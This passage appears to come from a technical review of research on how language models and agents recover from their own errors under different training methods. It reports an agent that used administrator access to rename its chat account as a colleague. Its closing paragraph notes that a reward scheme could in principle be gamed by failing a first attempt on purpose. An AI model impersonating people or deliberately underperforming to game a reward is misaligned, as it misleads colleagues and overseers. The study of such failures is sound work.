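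Other models gained much less from similar training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models played poorly at first. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

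Qwen already verified results and backtracked fairly often before reinforcement learning, while Llama rarely did. To test whether this difference caused the gap, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these behaviours. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. The result was the same when every example solution ended in a wrong answer, as long as the solutions showed these behaviours. Examples that contained only filler text of the same length left Llama at roughly 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help.

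Reinforcement learning was also selective. When a model had been given examples of four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened two kinds of planning. Late in training, Qwen often stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried another combination, which a count of explicit checks would have missed.

These results fit the calculation above, in which training can only amplify behaviour that already occurs in successful attempts. They do not show that the models became better at repairing mistakes in ordinary mathematics, because in Countdown failed combinations are a normal part of the search and the target number makes each failure obvious.

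The results also suggest that preference fine-tuning could harm recovery indirectly. In recipes like Tülu 3's, it comes just before RLVR. If it makes backtracking very rare, RLVR has fewer instances to reinforce, even if the model can still backtrack. Comparing RLVR runs that start from the SFT checkpoint with ones that start from the DPO checkpoint would test this.

### Recovery before and after training

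Lin and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of recovery before and after RLVR. Their "base" model is Qwen3-0.6B, an instruction-tuned model, with its reasoning mode switched off. They trained it for 100 steps on competition mathematics, rewarding correct answers, and repeated the training three times.

For the recovery test, Lin and colleagues made 193 pairs of partial solutions from 156 problems. The two solutions in each pair stopped at the same equation, but one had a wrong digit in the last step. They also tested a version of the starting model that wrote longer answers without any training on rewards. They made this version by moving the model's parameters along a direction they had found to control answer length.

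| Model | Correct after clean prefix | Correct after corrupted prefix | Corruption penalty | Tokens written after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.4% | 8.8% | 30.6 points | 294 |
| Shifted toward longer answers | 44.8% | 17.9% | 26.9 points | 891 |
| Shifted twice as far | 21.4% | 7.3% | 14.1 points | 1,703 |
| After RLVR, run A | 57.5% | 48.7% | 8.8 points | 1,290 |
| After RLVR, run C | 58.3% | 53.8% | 4.5 points | 958 |

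A separate evaluation of all three runs gave recovery rates of 46.6%, 42.9% and 52.6%. Accuracy after an error rose about fivefold, and the corruption penalty shrank. The model that was shifted twice as far also had a smaller penalty than the starting model, but only because it often failed after clean prefixes too.

Longer answers do not explain the gain in recovery. Run C wrote about as much as the model that had been shifted toward longer answers, but it recovered three times as often. Run C's recovery also kept improving after about 20 training steps, when its answers had stopped getting much longer.

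RLVR made the model more likely to recover with or without an explicit rewrite phrase, so it taught more than the phrases themselves. The share of continuations that reached the right answer rose from 7.8% to between 40% and 46% without such a phrase, and from 24% to between 64% and 68% with one. Slightly more than half of all recoveries in runs A and C contained no rewrite phrase. In some of these, the model still pointed out the error in other words, since 61% to 77% of recoveries across the three runs showed some sign that it had detected the error. The model openly started over in at most 3.3% of recoveries.

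The trained model also wrote rewrite phrases after more than a fifth of the clean prefixes, up from 4%. Its accuracy after clean prefixes still rose, so any accuracy lost to mistaken revisions was smaller than the gains from other improvements.

With no prefix, the starting model solved 33.2% of the problems, so a corrupted prefix lowered its accuracy by about 24 points. After RLVR, the model from run A solved 57.6% with no prefix, and a corrupted prefix lowered its accuracy by 9 to 11 points. The true drop is probably larger, because 43% of the trained model's attempts with no prefix hit the length limit.

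Some of the improvement may come from restoring an ability the model already had in its reasoning mode. Tsui found a huge difference between the reasoning and non-reasoning modes of a larger Qwen3 model. Lin and colleagues found that RLVR raised ordinary accuracy by only 6 points with reasoning switched on, but they do not report how the starting model did on the recovery test in that mode. The evidence is therefore strong that RLVR makes this model recover when it otherwise would not, but weaker that RLVR creates a new ability.

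The errors were also injected, and a wrong digit is simpler than many natural mistakes. But the improvement agrees with *BODHI*, in which RLVR made models turn back more often in mazes and cope better with distracting steps. Agents that act over many steps get feedback from an environment as well as from a final check, which changes what reinforcement learning can teach them.

### Undoing the effects of bad examples

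Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested whether SFT on faulty solutions leaves lasting damage. They used OLMo-2-1B, which in their study is a true base model. They sorted 601 wrong answers from a preliminary training run into six types of error, such as using the wrong operation or skipping a step. They then put these types of error into correct GSM8K solutions and carried each error through to the final answer.

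The researchers varied the share of faulty examples from none to all across 361 versions of the training data. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. After SFT alone, the average share of problems solved fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every example was faulty. GRPO then brought the models to about 60%, regardless of how much of the SFT data was faulty. The worst version ended less than two points below the one that started from clean examples.

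Eight very short examples of false arithmetic, one of which gave the sum of 655 and 115 as 26, worked even better. After SFT on these examples, the model reached 69.3% with GRPO, compared with 35.0% for GRPO without SFT. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly taught the format of a solution, while reinforcement learning taught the model to reason correctly within it.

"Recovery" in this study means that training restored a model's accuracy, not that the model corrected an error in a particular answer. The study is relevant here because it shows how much lost accuracy reinforcement learning can restore. Whether the same holds after DPO is unknown, and GSM8K may be an easy case because its problems usually have a short, direct solution. Countdown requires search, and Gandhi and colleagues found that examples with the right format but no useful behaviours did not help on that task.

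### When reinforcement learning adds little

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, found that reinforcement learning alone produced little self-correction in Korean. They started from "vanilla LLMs", which could mean base models or chat models, but at least Qwen3-8B had already learned to reason at length. For each dataset, they chose 100 problems that a model had failed, showed the trained model the wrong solution and checked whether it found and fixed the mistake.

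In a second version of the experiment, they first adjusted a small number of neurons that are important for processing Korean. They trained these neurons on solutions with self-corrections that moved from English through a mixture of languages to Korean.

| Starting model | Korean dataset | Corrected, reinforcement learning alone | Corrected, neuron tuning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 4% | 60% |
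| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH | 29% | 68% |

The test is useful because it uses mistakes that the models really made. Its results contradict the idea that rewarding correct answers is always enough, but they fit the condition that the behaviour must already occur. Before reinforcement learning, Llama corrected about 68% of faulty solutions in a separate English test and only 35% in the Korean version. Reinforcement learning without the tuning also had little effect overall, raising ordinary accuracy by 0.2 to 3.4 points.

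The comparison does not show how much of the later success came from reinforcement learning, because the tuning data contained corrections. Kim and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's low figures on GSM8K to its ability to solve most of those problems without correction, but this is unconvincing because the test used problems the model had failed.

The same study includes a rare example of DPO on preference pairs that favour self-correction over an ordinary correct solution. On the separate Korean test, DPO raised the rate of successful corrections from 34.7% to 35.2% for Llama and from 39.3% to 43.9% for Qwen2.5, while the neuron tuning reached 43.2% and 55.4%, respectively. DPO was not very effective, but it did not reduce self-correction when the preference labels favoured self-correction.

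Bangera and Gupta give another reason to doubt that RLVR teaches models to recognise errors. As described earlier, the internal error signal in OLMo-2-1B stayed nearly constant during RLVR. (Their paper also says "base model", but the model is the Instruct version.) A control experiment, in which they trained a similar probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones, makes this result more convincing. The probe scored 0.93 at the final answer but did little better than chance at the intermediate reasoning steps. The method could therefore detect changes from training, but it detected them only in the answer.

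This does not conflict with the gains Lin and colleagues measured, because RLVR may teach a model to act on an internal signal it already has. But the two studies used different models, and OLMo-2-1B's accuracy rose only slightly, so there may have been little change to find. Measuring recovery and the internal signal in the same checkpoints would show whether one can improve without the other.

### Reflection that only confirms an answer

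Even in models that reflect at length, most reflection doesn't change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models, four trained with reinforcement learning and four by distillation, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find every place where a text reached a possible answer, and counted the text between each possible answer and the next as a reflection.

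Over 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is unsurprising if the reward doesn't penalize length.

The 2% figure understates how often models recover from mistakes. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right on its first answer, then checks each answer four times. If it corrects 3 of its 20 wrong answers, fewer than 1% of its 400 reflections are corrections, but it has corrected 15% of its wrong answers. The figure also leaves out corrections made before the first answer. A model that makes an error in the third line and fixes it in the fourth has recovered, but Kang and colleagues would record only a correct first answer.

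*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) looks at that earlier part of the text and also concludes that self-correction is overstated. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when the first reasoning step was wrong. But a first step counted as wrong whenever the model answered incorrectly from that step alone, so a sound step that left most of the problem unsolved could count as an error. And because the model learned from R1's texts, its weaknesses may not apply to models trained directly with RLVR.

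Kang and colleagues also tested what reflections contribute as training data. They cut reasoning texts after each answer from the first to the sixth, and fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on equal amounts of each kind. Training on texts with six answers instead of one raised final accuracy by about 4 points on average. Only 0.3 points of this gain came from later corrections, and the rest came from better first answers. But the researchers kept only texts that led to the correct result wherever they were cut, so the first answer in each was already right. The training data therefore showed many correct answers being confirmed but no wrong first answers being replaced, which makes the experiment a poor test of whether late correction can be taught.

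## Recovery by agents over many steps

A language model works as an agent when it acts on something outside its own text. It clicks a button, runs a program or changes a database, then reads the response and chooses its next action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

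Unlike a wrong number in a solution, such a mistake can show up in the environment's responses, even if the agent would not find it by rereading its own text. In this run, two responses contained evidence of the mistake, but the agent did not act on them. The mistake also changed something outside the text, so recognizing it would not have restored the account's name. Some actions, such as a payment, may be impossible to undo. The failed actions and the responses to them also stay in the agent's input and can influence everything it does next.

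Feedback makes errors easier to notice. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival simulation, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they struggled to complete long chains of steps when no error message prompted them. But evidence of a mistake is often not enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough for them to recover in only 35 runs, mostly because the fault lay in a plan or policy that they would have followed again. Because the sample contains only failures, it does not show how often agents recover.

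Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) provide a better estimate in *When to Intervene?*, using 1,403 natural errors from both successful and failed runs. Agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, typically within two or three steps. In about a quarter of the recoveries, the agent showed no sign of recognising the error. On desktop tasks where all three tested models made mistakes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%.

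Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but 18.0% when they recovered from only some, about the same as the 20.6% when they recovered from none. Runs with partial recovery contain at least two errors by definition, so their tasks were probably harder.

### How errors lead to more errors

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to $s$ is therefore

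$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If an agent is 99% accurate at each step, its chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps. If it also repaired half of its errors without taking extra steps, its chance would fall to one half after about 138 steps. Both figures assume that a past mistake does not make the next one more likely.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested that assumption with a simple task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of words with a number for each. It is then given one word per turn and must add that word's number to a running total. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the totals are 88, 57 and −7.

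The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that wrote 47 instead of 57, then correctly added the next number to 47, would be counted as making only one mistake. This separates new errors from old ones carried forward, but it does not measure whether the model corrects its earlier errors.

With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. Its accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, either because the history grew longer or because it contained more errors.

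To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased, an effect they call self-conditioning.

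Length alone reduced accuracy less in larger models. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all chat models, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning has the same source as learning from examples in the prompt. Language models continue patterns in their input, including patterns of wrong answers, and larger models do this better.

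Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The chat software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer to their previous answers in their new reasoning. They may therefore have avoided the effect without detecting the errors.

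The other remedies worked less well:

- **Asking for a check.** The prompt told models to verify the previous total and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their input limit sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.
- **Shortening the history.** Keeping only the most recent turns improved accuracy considerably. It works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs, which is not true of most tasks.

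Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested whether a model corrects an error in a value it carries from step to step. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, had to number each record it processed. At about step 100, Serval raised the number in the model's last answer by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number instead of correcting it, although it had counted without error before. When Serval put a reminder of the true number before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

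Self-conditioning also seems to occur in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them looked like self-conditioning, though such judgements are subjective. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. They paused runs and inserted failed actions with their error messages into the history, without changing the simulated house or the number of actions left. One failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered it, but the failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more. These effects are much smaller than the raw gap between runs with and without errors. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without errors and 8.2% of runs with them, but much of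 that gap probably exists because harder tasks lead to more errors.

### Cleaning the history and fixing the world

These results suggest that deleting failures from an agent's history can help. In the ALFWorld experiment, removing one failed action raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, but the removed actions had not changed anything in the house. When an error has changed the environment, deleting it from the history can hide work that remains.

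In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents that had entered a wrong value in a grid, such as a weekly plan, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured the share of the next few entries that were correct at the end. That share fell from 50% to 44% when they rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value but left the wrong one in the grid. When they left the error in the history and added a note with the correct value, the share was 66%, compared with 51% for a note without useful content.

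The correct value was visible in both edited histories, so seeing it was not enough for recovery. Because the false history made the entry look finished, the model may have been less likely to return to it. But the note also appeared as a user's message, while the false entry appeared as the agent's own action, so the blind spot could explain some of the difference. In a further test, a note that identified the wrong entry without giving the right value had no clear effect, so most of the benefit came from receiving the right value rather than from being warned.

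### Conversations that do not recover

In a conversation, the user takes the place of the environment, and the model's early error is often a guess. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete requests into parts and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours. The last message changes the answer to five hours, so the model has to abandon its first answer.

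All 15 models did worse when a task was given in parts over several turns, by 39% on average across six kinds of task. Putting the same parts into a single message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so dividing the task into parts explains little of the drop. The reasoning models o3 and R1 lost about as much as the others. They gave longer answers, which tended to contain more assumptions. Reasoning prevented self-conditioning in the running-total task, where each turn supplied everything needed for the next step, but it did not stop models from guessing at missing information and then relying on the guess.

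Performance also became erratic. The gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same request more than doubled, while its best attempts got only 16% worse. The models could usually still do the task if the conversation went well, which suggests that the problem was mainly unreliability, not a lack of ability.

Repeating the facts helped two chat models, but only partly. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

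| Model | All parts in one message | One part per message | One part per message, then all repeated at the end | All earlier parts repeated in each message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

Even when the user repeated all the necessary information in the final message, scores were 14 to 18 points lower than when the conversation began with that information. The earlier exchange, including the model's own premature answers, must account for most of this loss, though the length of that exchange may also contribute.

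*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, not to an inability to handle such conversations. It reports a method that substantially reduces the loss in several models. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews related evidence that models rely too heavily on earlier errors in a conversation, including a finding that removing all of an assistant's previous replies sometimes does no harm. Neither explanation identifies which stage of training is responsible, and the models Laban and Hayashi tested had all been through several stages.

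### What reinforcement learning over many turns improves

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B agents before and after one stage of GRPO training on tasks that take many turns, with rewards only for final success. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees which tests fail and can revise it. The other main tasks involve tool calls and database queries.

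To judge single actions, the researchers put Qwen3-4B and its trained version in the same situation and sampled 16 actions from each. They scored each FrozenLake move by its exact value, which they could calculate, and each DeepCoder-MT program by the share of tests it passed. They then repeated the comparison after injecting an error, which was a random move away from the goal in FrozenLake and damage to the program by a smaller model in DeepCoder-MT.

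| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's actions better, ordinary situations | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained model's actions better, after an injected error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Task completed after an injected error, starting model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Task completed after an injected error, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained model was slightly worse on average at choosing an ordinary next action, but clearly better at choosing one after a mistake. This contrast is stronger evidence of improved recovery than the completion rates, which could also rise because the trained model completes more tasks in general. Zhu and colleagues call their injected errors proxies, not a rigorous definition of an error.

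A third test used real mistakes from 191 runs, about half from each model, that contained a faulty tool call. The researchers had both models take the next action after the faulty call. The trained model corrected the call in 41.4% of cases and the starting model in 27.2%. The trained model therefore recovered more often from both injected and natural errors, but it still failed to correct most faulty calls in its next action.

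During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the quality of single actions fell by 0.097. A reward for final success can produce this pattern because a repaired run receives the same reward as a flawless one. A weaker first program may still be a reasonable choice when the agent can read the test results and try again.

The training may have taught the model to combine actions it could already produce. Qwen3-4B assigned roughly similar probabilities to the trained model's individual actions and to its own. But the trained models still did better when each model had many attempts at a task, so the starting models rarely combined those actions into a successful run.

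Zhu and colleagues call Qwen3-4B a base model, but it had probably already been post-trained, because Qwen releases the pretrained-only model separately as Qwen3-4B-Base. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of further reinforcement learning and provides no direct evidence about preference fine-tuning. The closest evidence is still Gumaan's small experiment with games, in which DPO made a model less likely to repeat a failed move.

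Other results suggest that reinforcement learning does not always help agents recover. Wang, An and colleagues also trained agents with rewards for the final result and looked at runs that contained an error. The success rate in these runs rose in four of six settings and fell in two. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 8.2% to 21.0% in ALFWorld and fell from 49.3% to 26.2% in mathematics with a code interpreter. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they did not test both models in the same situations.

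### Recovery when turns are limited

An agent needs more than one turn to repair its mistakes. In a hypothetical comparison, one agent's first program works 40% of the time and each later revision works 10% of the time, while both figures are 30% for a second agent. With one turn, the first agent succeeds more often, by 40% to 30%. With three turns, the second leads by 66% to 51%, and with ten, by 97% to 77%.

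Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern when they limited the number of turns. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual turns and with the full number. BudgetMix is Zhu and colleagues' modified training method.

| Task | Turns allowed | Starting model | Standard training | BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 25% | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
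| FrozenLake | 100% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| Tool calls | 25% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| Tool calls | 100% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| Database queries | 25% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
| Database queries | 100% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

With few turns, standard training brought no benefit on any of the four tasks, even though an agent can in principle write a correct program or query in its first turn. A test with a tight turn limit can therefore miss a real improvement in recovery. The lack of benefit with few turns also matters in use when an action cannot be undone, because avoiding a mistake is then worth more than being able to repair it.

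BudgetMix changes only the turn limit during training. For each task, it randomly sets the limit to 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the usual number of turns, and shows the model how many turns remain. A run that does not succeed within its limit gets no reward. Under a short limit, the model can get the reward only if its early actions are good, while longer limits still let it practise recovering from mistakes.

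BudgetMix raised success by an average of 7.5 points over standard training across both model sizes and three training algorithms when only a quarter of the turns were available. With all turns available, the two methods performed about equally. BudgetMix also prevented the decline in the quality of single actions. Some of its advantage may come from practice with short limits, since standard training always used the full number of turns.

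Rewarding good individual actions can also reduce the dependence on extra turns, but it requires a reliable judgement of each action. In FrozenLake, rewards based on the exact value of each move kept performance more stable when turns were scarce. No such calculation exists for tool calls, and even a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could not judge them reliably enough to be used instead.

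## Training methods that teach recovery

RLVR rewards recovery only indirectly, when repairing a mistake leads to the right final result. Some researchers have trained for recovery directly, by showing a model a mistake and teaching it how to continue. They have tried this in pretraining, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Others have tried to get the same effect without retraining the model.

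### Corrections in pretraining text

Writers usually delete mistakes they notice, so published text seldom contains an error followed immediately by its correction. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether adding such passages to pretraining helps. They pretrained models from scratch on word problems generated by a program, which also supplied every correct step. Each problem describes how quantities depend on one another, such as the number of each type of backpack in several schools' classrooms, and the solution computes them one at a time. The arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps it easy and leaves the order of the steps as the main difficulty.

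The typical mistake in these problems is to start on a quantity before computing the ones it depends on. Before each correct step in the training solutions, the program had a fixed probability of naming a quantity that could not be computed yet, followed by a special token meaning "go back". All models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more errors in their data saw fewer problems.

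The medium training problems needed at most 15 operations and the hard ones at most 21. The table shows accuracy on longer problems, with the average over all tests in the last column.

| Error rate in training | Medium, 23 operations, question at the end | Medium, 23 operations, question at the start | Hard, 32 operations, question at the end | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 78.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
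| 0.05 | 83.9% | 78.8% | 86.9% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 81.7% | 87.2% | 94.9% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| 0.4 | 90.6% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 94.5% | 93.9% | 97.5% |

Training on so many mistakes did not make the models error-prone. At an error rate of 0.2, they used the go-back token fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, and at 0.5 they used it two to four times. The errors do little harm because they are spread over many options. Suppose a step has two correct openings and eight wrong ones, and half the training examples use a wrong one. Each correct opening then has a 25% probability and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks likely tokens still opens correctly. Leaving the wrong openings out of the training loss made little difference to accuracy (97.7% versus 97.5% on average at the highest rate).

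Detecting errors and retrying did not match these results. Right after a model pretrained only on clean solutions named a quantity it could not yet compute, a probe of its internal activity detected the error about 60% of the time. When the probe detected an error, Ye and colleagues deleted the sentence and let the model try again, up to ten times per solution. On the longest medium problems, this raised accuracy only from about 78% to 80%. A perfect detector would have raised it to about 85%.

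Correction was also hard to add later. When the researchers fine-tuned a model trained only on error-free solutions, updating a small add-on brought no significant gain. Updating all the parameters helped, but it took so much data that it resembled further pretraining. Ye and colleagues therefore advise strongly against leaving correction to fine-tuning. That advice seems too strict for ordinary language models, since Tsui's fine-tuning on 5,306 reasoning texts greatly improved Llama's correction of errors in its own turn. Unlike the error-free solutions, Llama's pretraining text presumably included examples of people correcting themselves.

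The inserted errors were mild in that the correction came right after the name of the wrong quantity, before the solution had computed anything from it. The models were therefore never trained to recover from an error that had already affected later steps. Some of the gain may also come from avoiding errors rather than recovering from them, because every false start in the data shows the model a step that is not yet possible. Outside such a synthetic setting, developers would need another source of errors. Ye and colleagues found that using a random later step of the same solution as the "mistake" worked nearly as well, and choosing such a step requires no understanding of the problem.

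### Preferring a repair to a continued error

Preference pairs can reward backtracking as easily as penalise it. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a version of DPO that compares single steps instead of whole answers. In the first stage, which follows an earlier method called Step-DPO, the model starts from the correct beginning of a solution and learns to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. In the second stage, the text already contains the wrong step, and the model learns to prefer repairing it.

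In the baker problem, the text so far would end with the false step "84 − 50 = 44". The preferred continuation would be "There is a mistake. 84 − 50 = 34", and the rejected one "44 ÷ 2 = 22". If $h$ is the text so far, including the error, $c$ the repair and $s$ the step that builds on the error, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(c \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid h)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(s \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid h)}\right)$$

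This method, which the paper calls reinforcement learning, uses the ordinary DPO loss and changes only the content of the preference pairs. The researchers built 8,416 pairs from an existing collection by putting one of 16 stock phrases, such as "Wait, something seems off", before the correct step. In a second version, GPT-4o also explained what was wrong.

They tested the method on seven post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average change in accuracy relative to the starting models, in percentage points, calculated from the individual results.

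| Training | MATH | GSM8K | Chinese university entrance exam | Undergraduate science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | +0.9 | +0.3 | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| Both stages | +1.1 | +0.7 | +3.8 | +3.8 |
| Both stages, with explanations | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.0 | +4.2 |

The repair pairs themselves added only 0.2 to 0.4 points on the two familiar benchmarks and more on the other two, which have only 385 and 272 problems. Some of the difference could come from the extra training in the second stage. The first stage was necessary, since without it one Qwen2 model scored 53.1% on MATH, slightly below its starting score of 53.9%.

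Changes in the models' corrections are harder to interpret. The paper defines a "self-correction rate" as the share of self-corrected solutions that end correctly. This rate rose in five models but fell from 37.0% to 28.8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 35.8% to 26.9% in Qwen3-8B, although both became more accurate overall. Under the paper's definition, the fall means that a smaller share of the corrected solutions were right. The researchers take it as a sign that these models corrected themselves more selectively, which would make sense if the rate measured how often a model corrects itself. After training, Llama flagged only about a third of its wrong steps. Two rival methods based on SFT flagged half or more but produced lower accuracy, so flagging more errors is not enough to make a model more accurate.

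Every pair in the second stage begins with a wrong step, which is probably a weakness because the model gets no practice in leaving correct steps alone. Pairs in which "There is a mistake" follows a correct step and is the rejected continuation could provide that practice. The gains are small, as they were when Korean researchers used DPO pairs that favoured self-correction, but none of the seven models became less accurate on the two main benchmarks.

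### Rewarding progress between two attempts

Imitating good corrections looks like the simplest way to learn them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, showed two ways in which it fails, and their explanation has outlasted the models they used. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve MATH problems, told it that there might be an error in its solution, and asked it to correct the error, if any, and rewrite the solution. The instruction was the same for right and wrong solutions. (They call the starting model a "base model", but it was a chat model.)

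The last two columns of the table give shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on the model's successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| SFT on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
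| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

One reason SFT can fail is that the errors in the training data differ from the model's own. As SFT on the paired answers went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of wrong answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Similarly, in a programming test, SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. This resembles the gap that Wu and colleagues found between injected and model-made errors.

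The other failure is collapse, in which the model stops revising its answers. In the fifth row of the table, the second attempt never changed whether an answer was right. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt removes the mismatch, because the model trains on its own answers, but it did not prevent the collapse. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, without learning to revise.

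SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues propose, uses two stages of reinforcement learning to avoid this. The first rewards only the second attempt and uses a strong KL penalty to keep first attempts close to those of the starting model. The model can then gain reward only by revising well. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

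$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, the second attempt gets a reward of 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for repeating a right one, 0 for repeating a wrong one, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Adding the reward for the first attempt gives a corrected answer a total of 3 (0 + 3) and an answer that was right both times a total of 2 (1 + 1), so a model could in principle increase its reward by failing the first attempt on purpose. There was little sign of this. First-attempt accuracy improved on MATH and fell only from 53.7% to 52.4% on the programming test, a difference of two problems.

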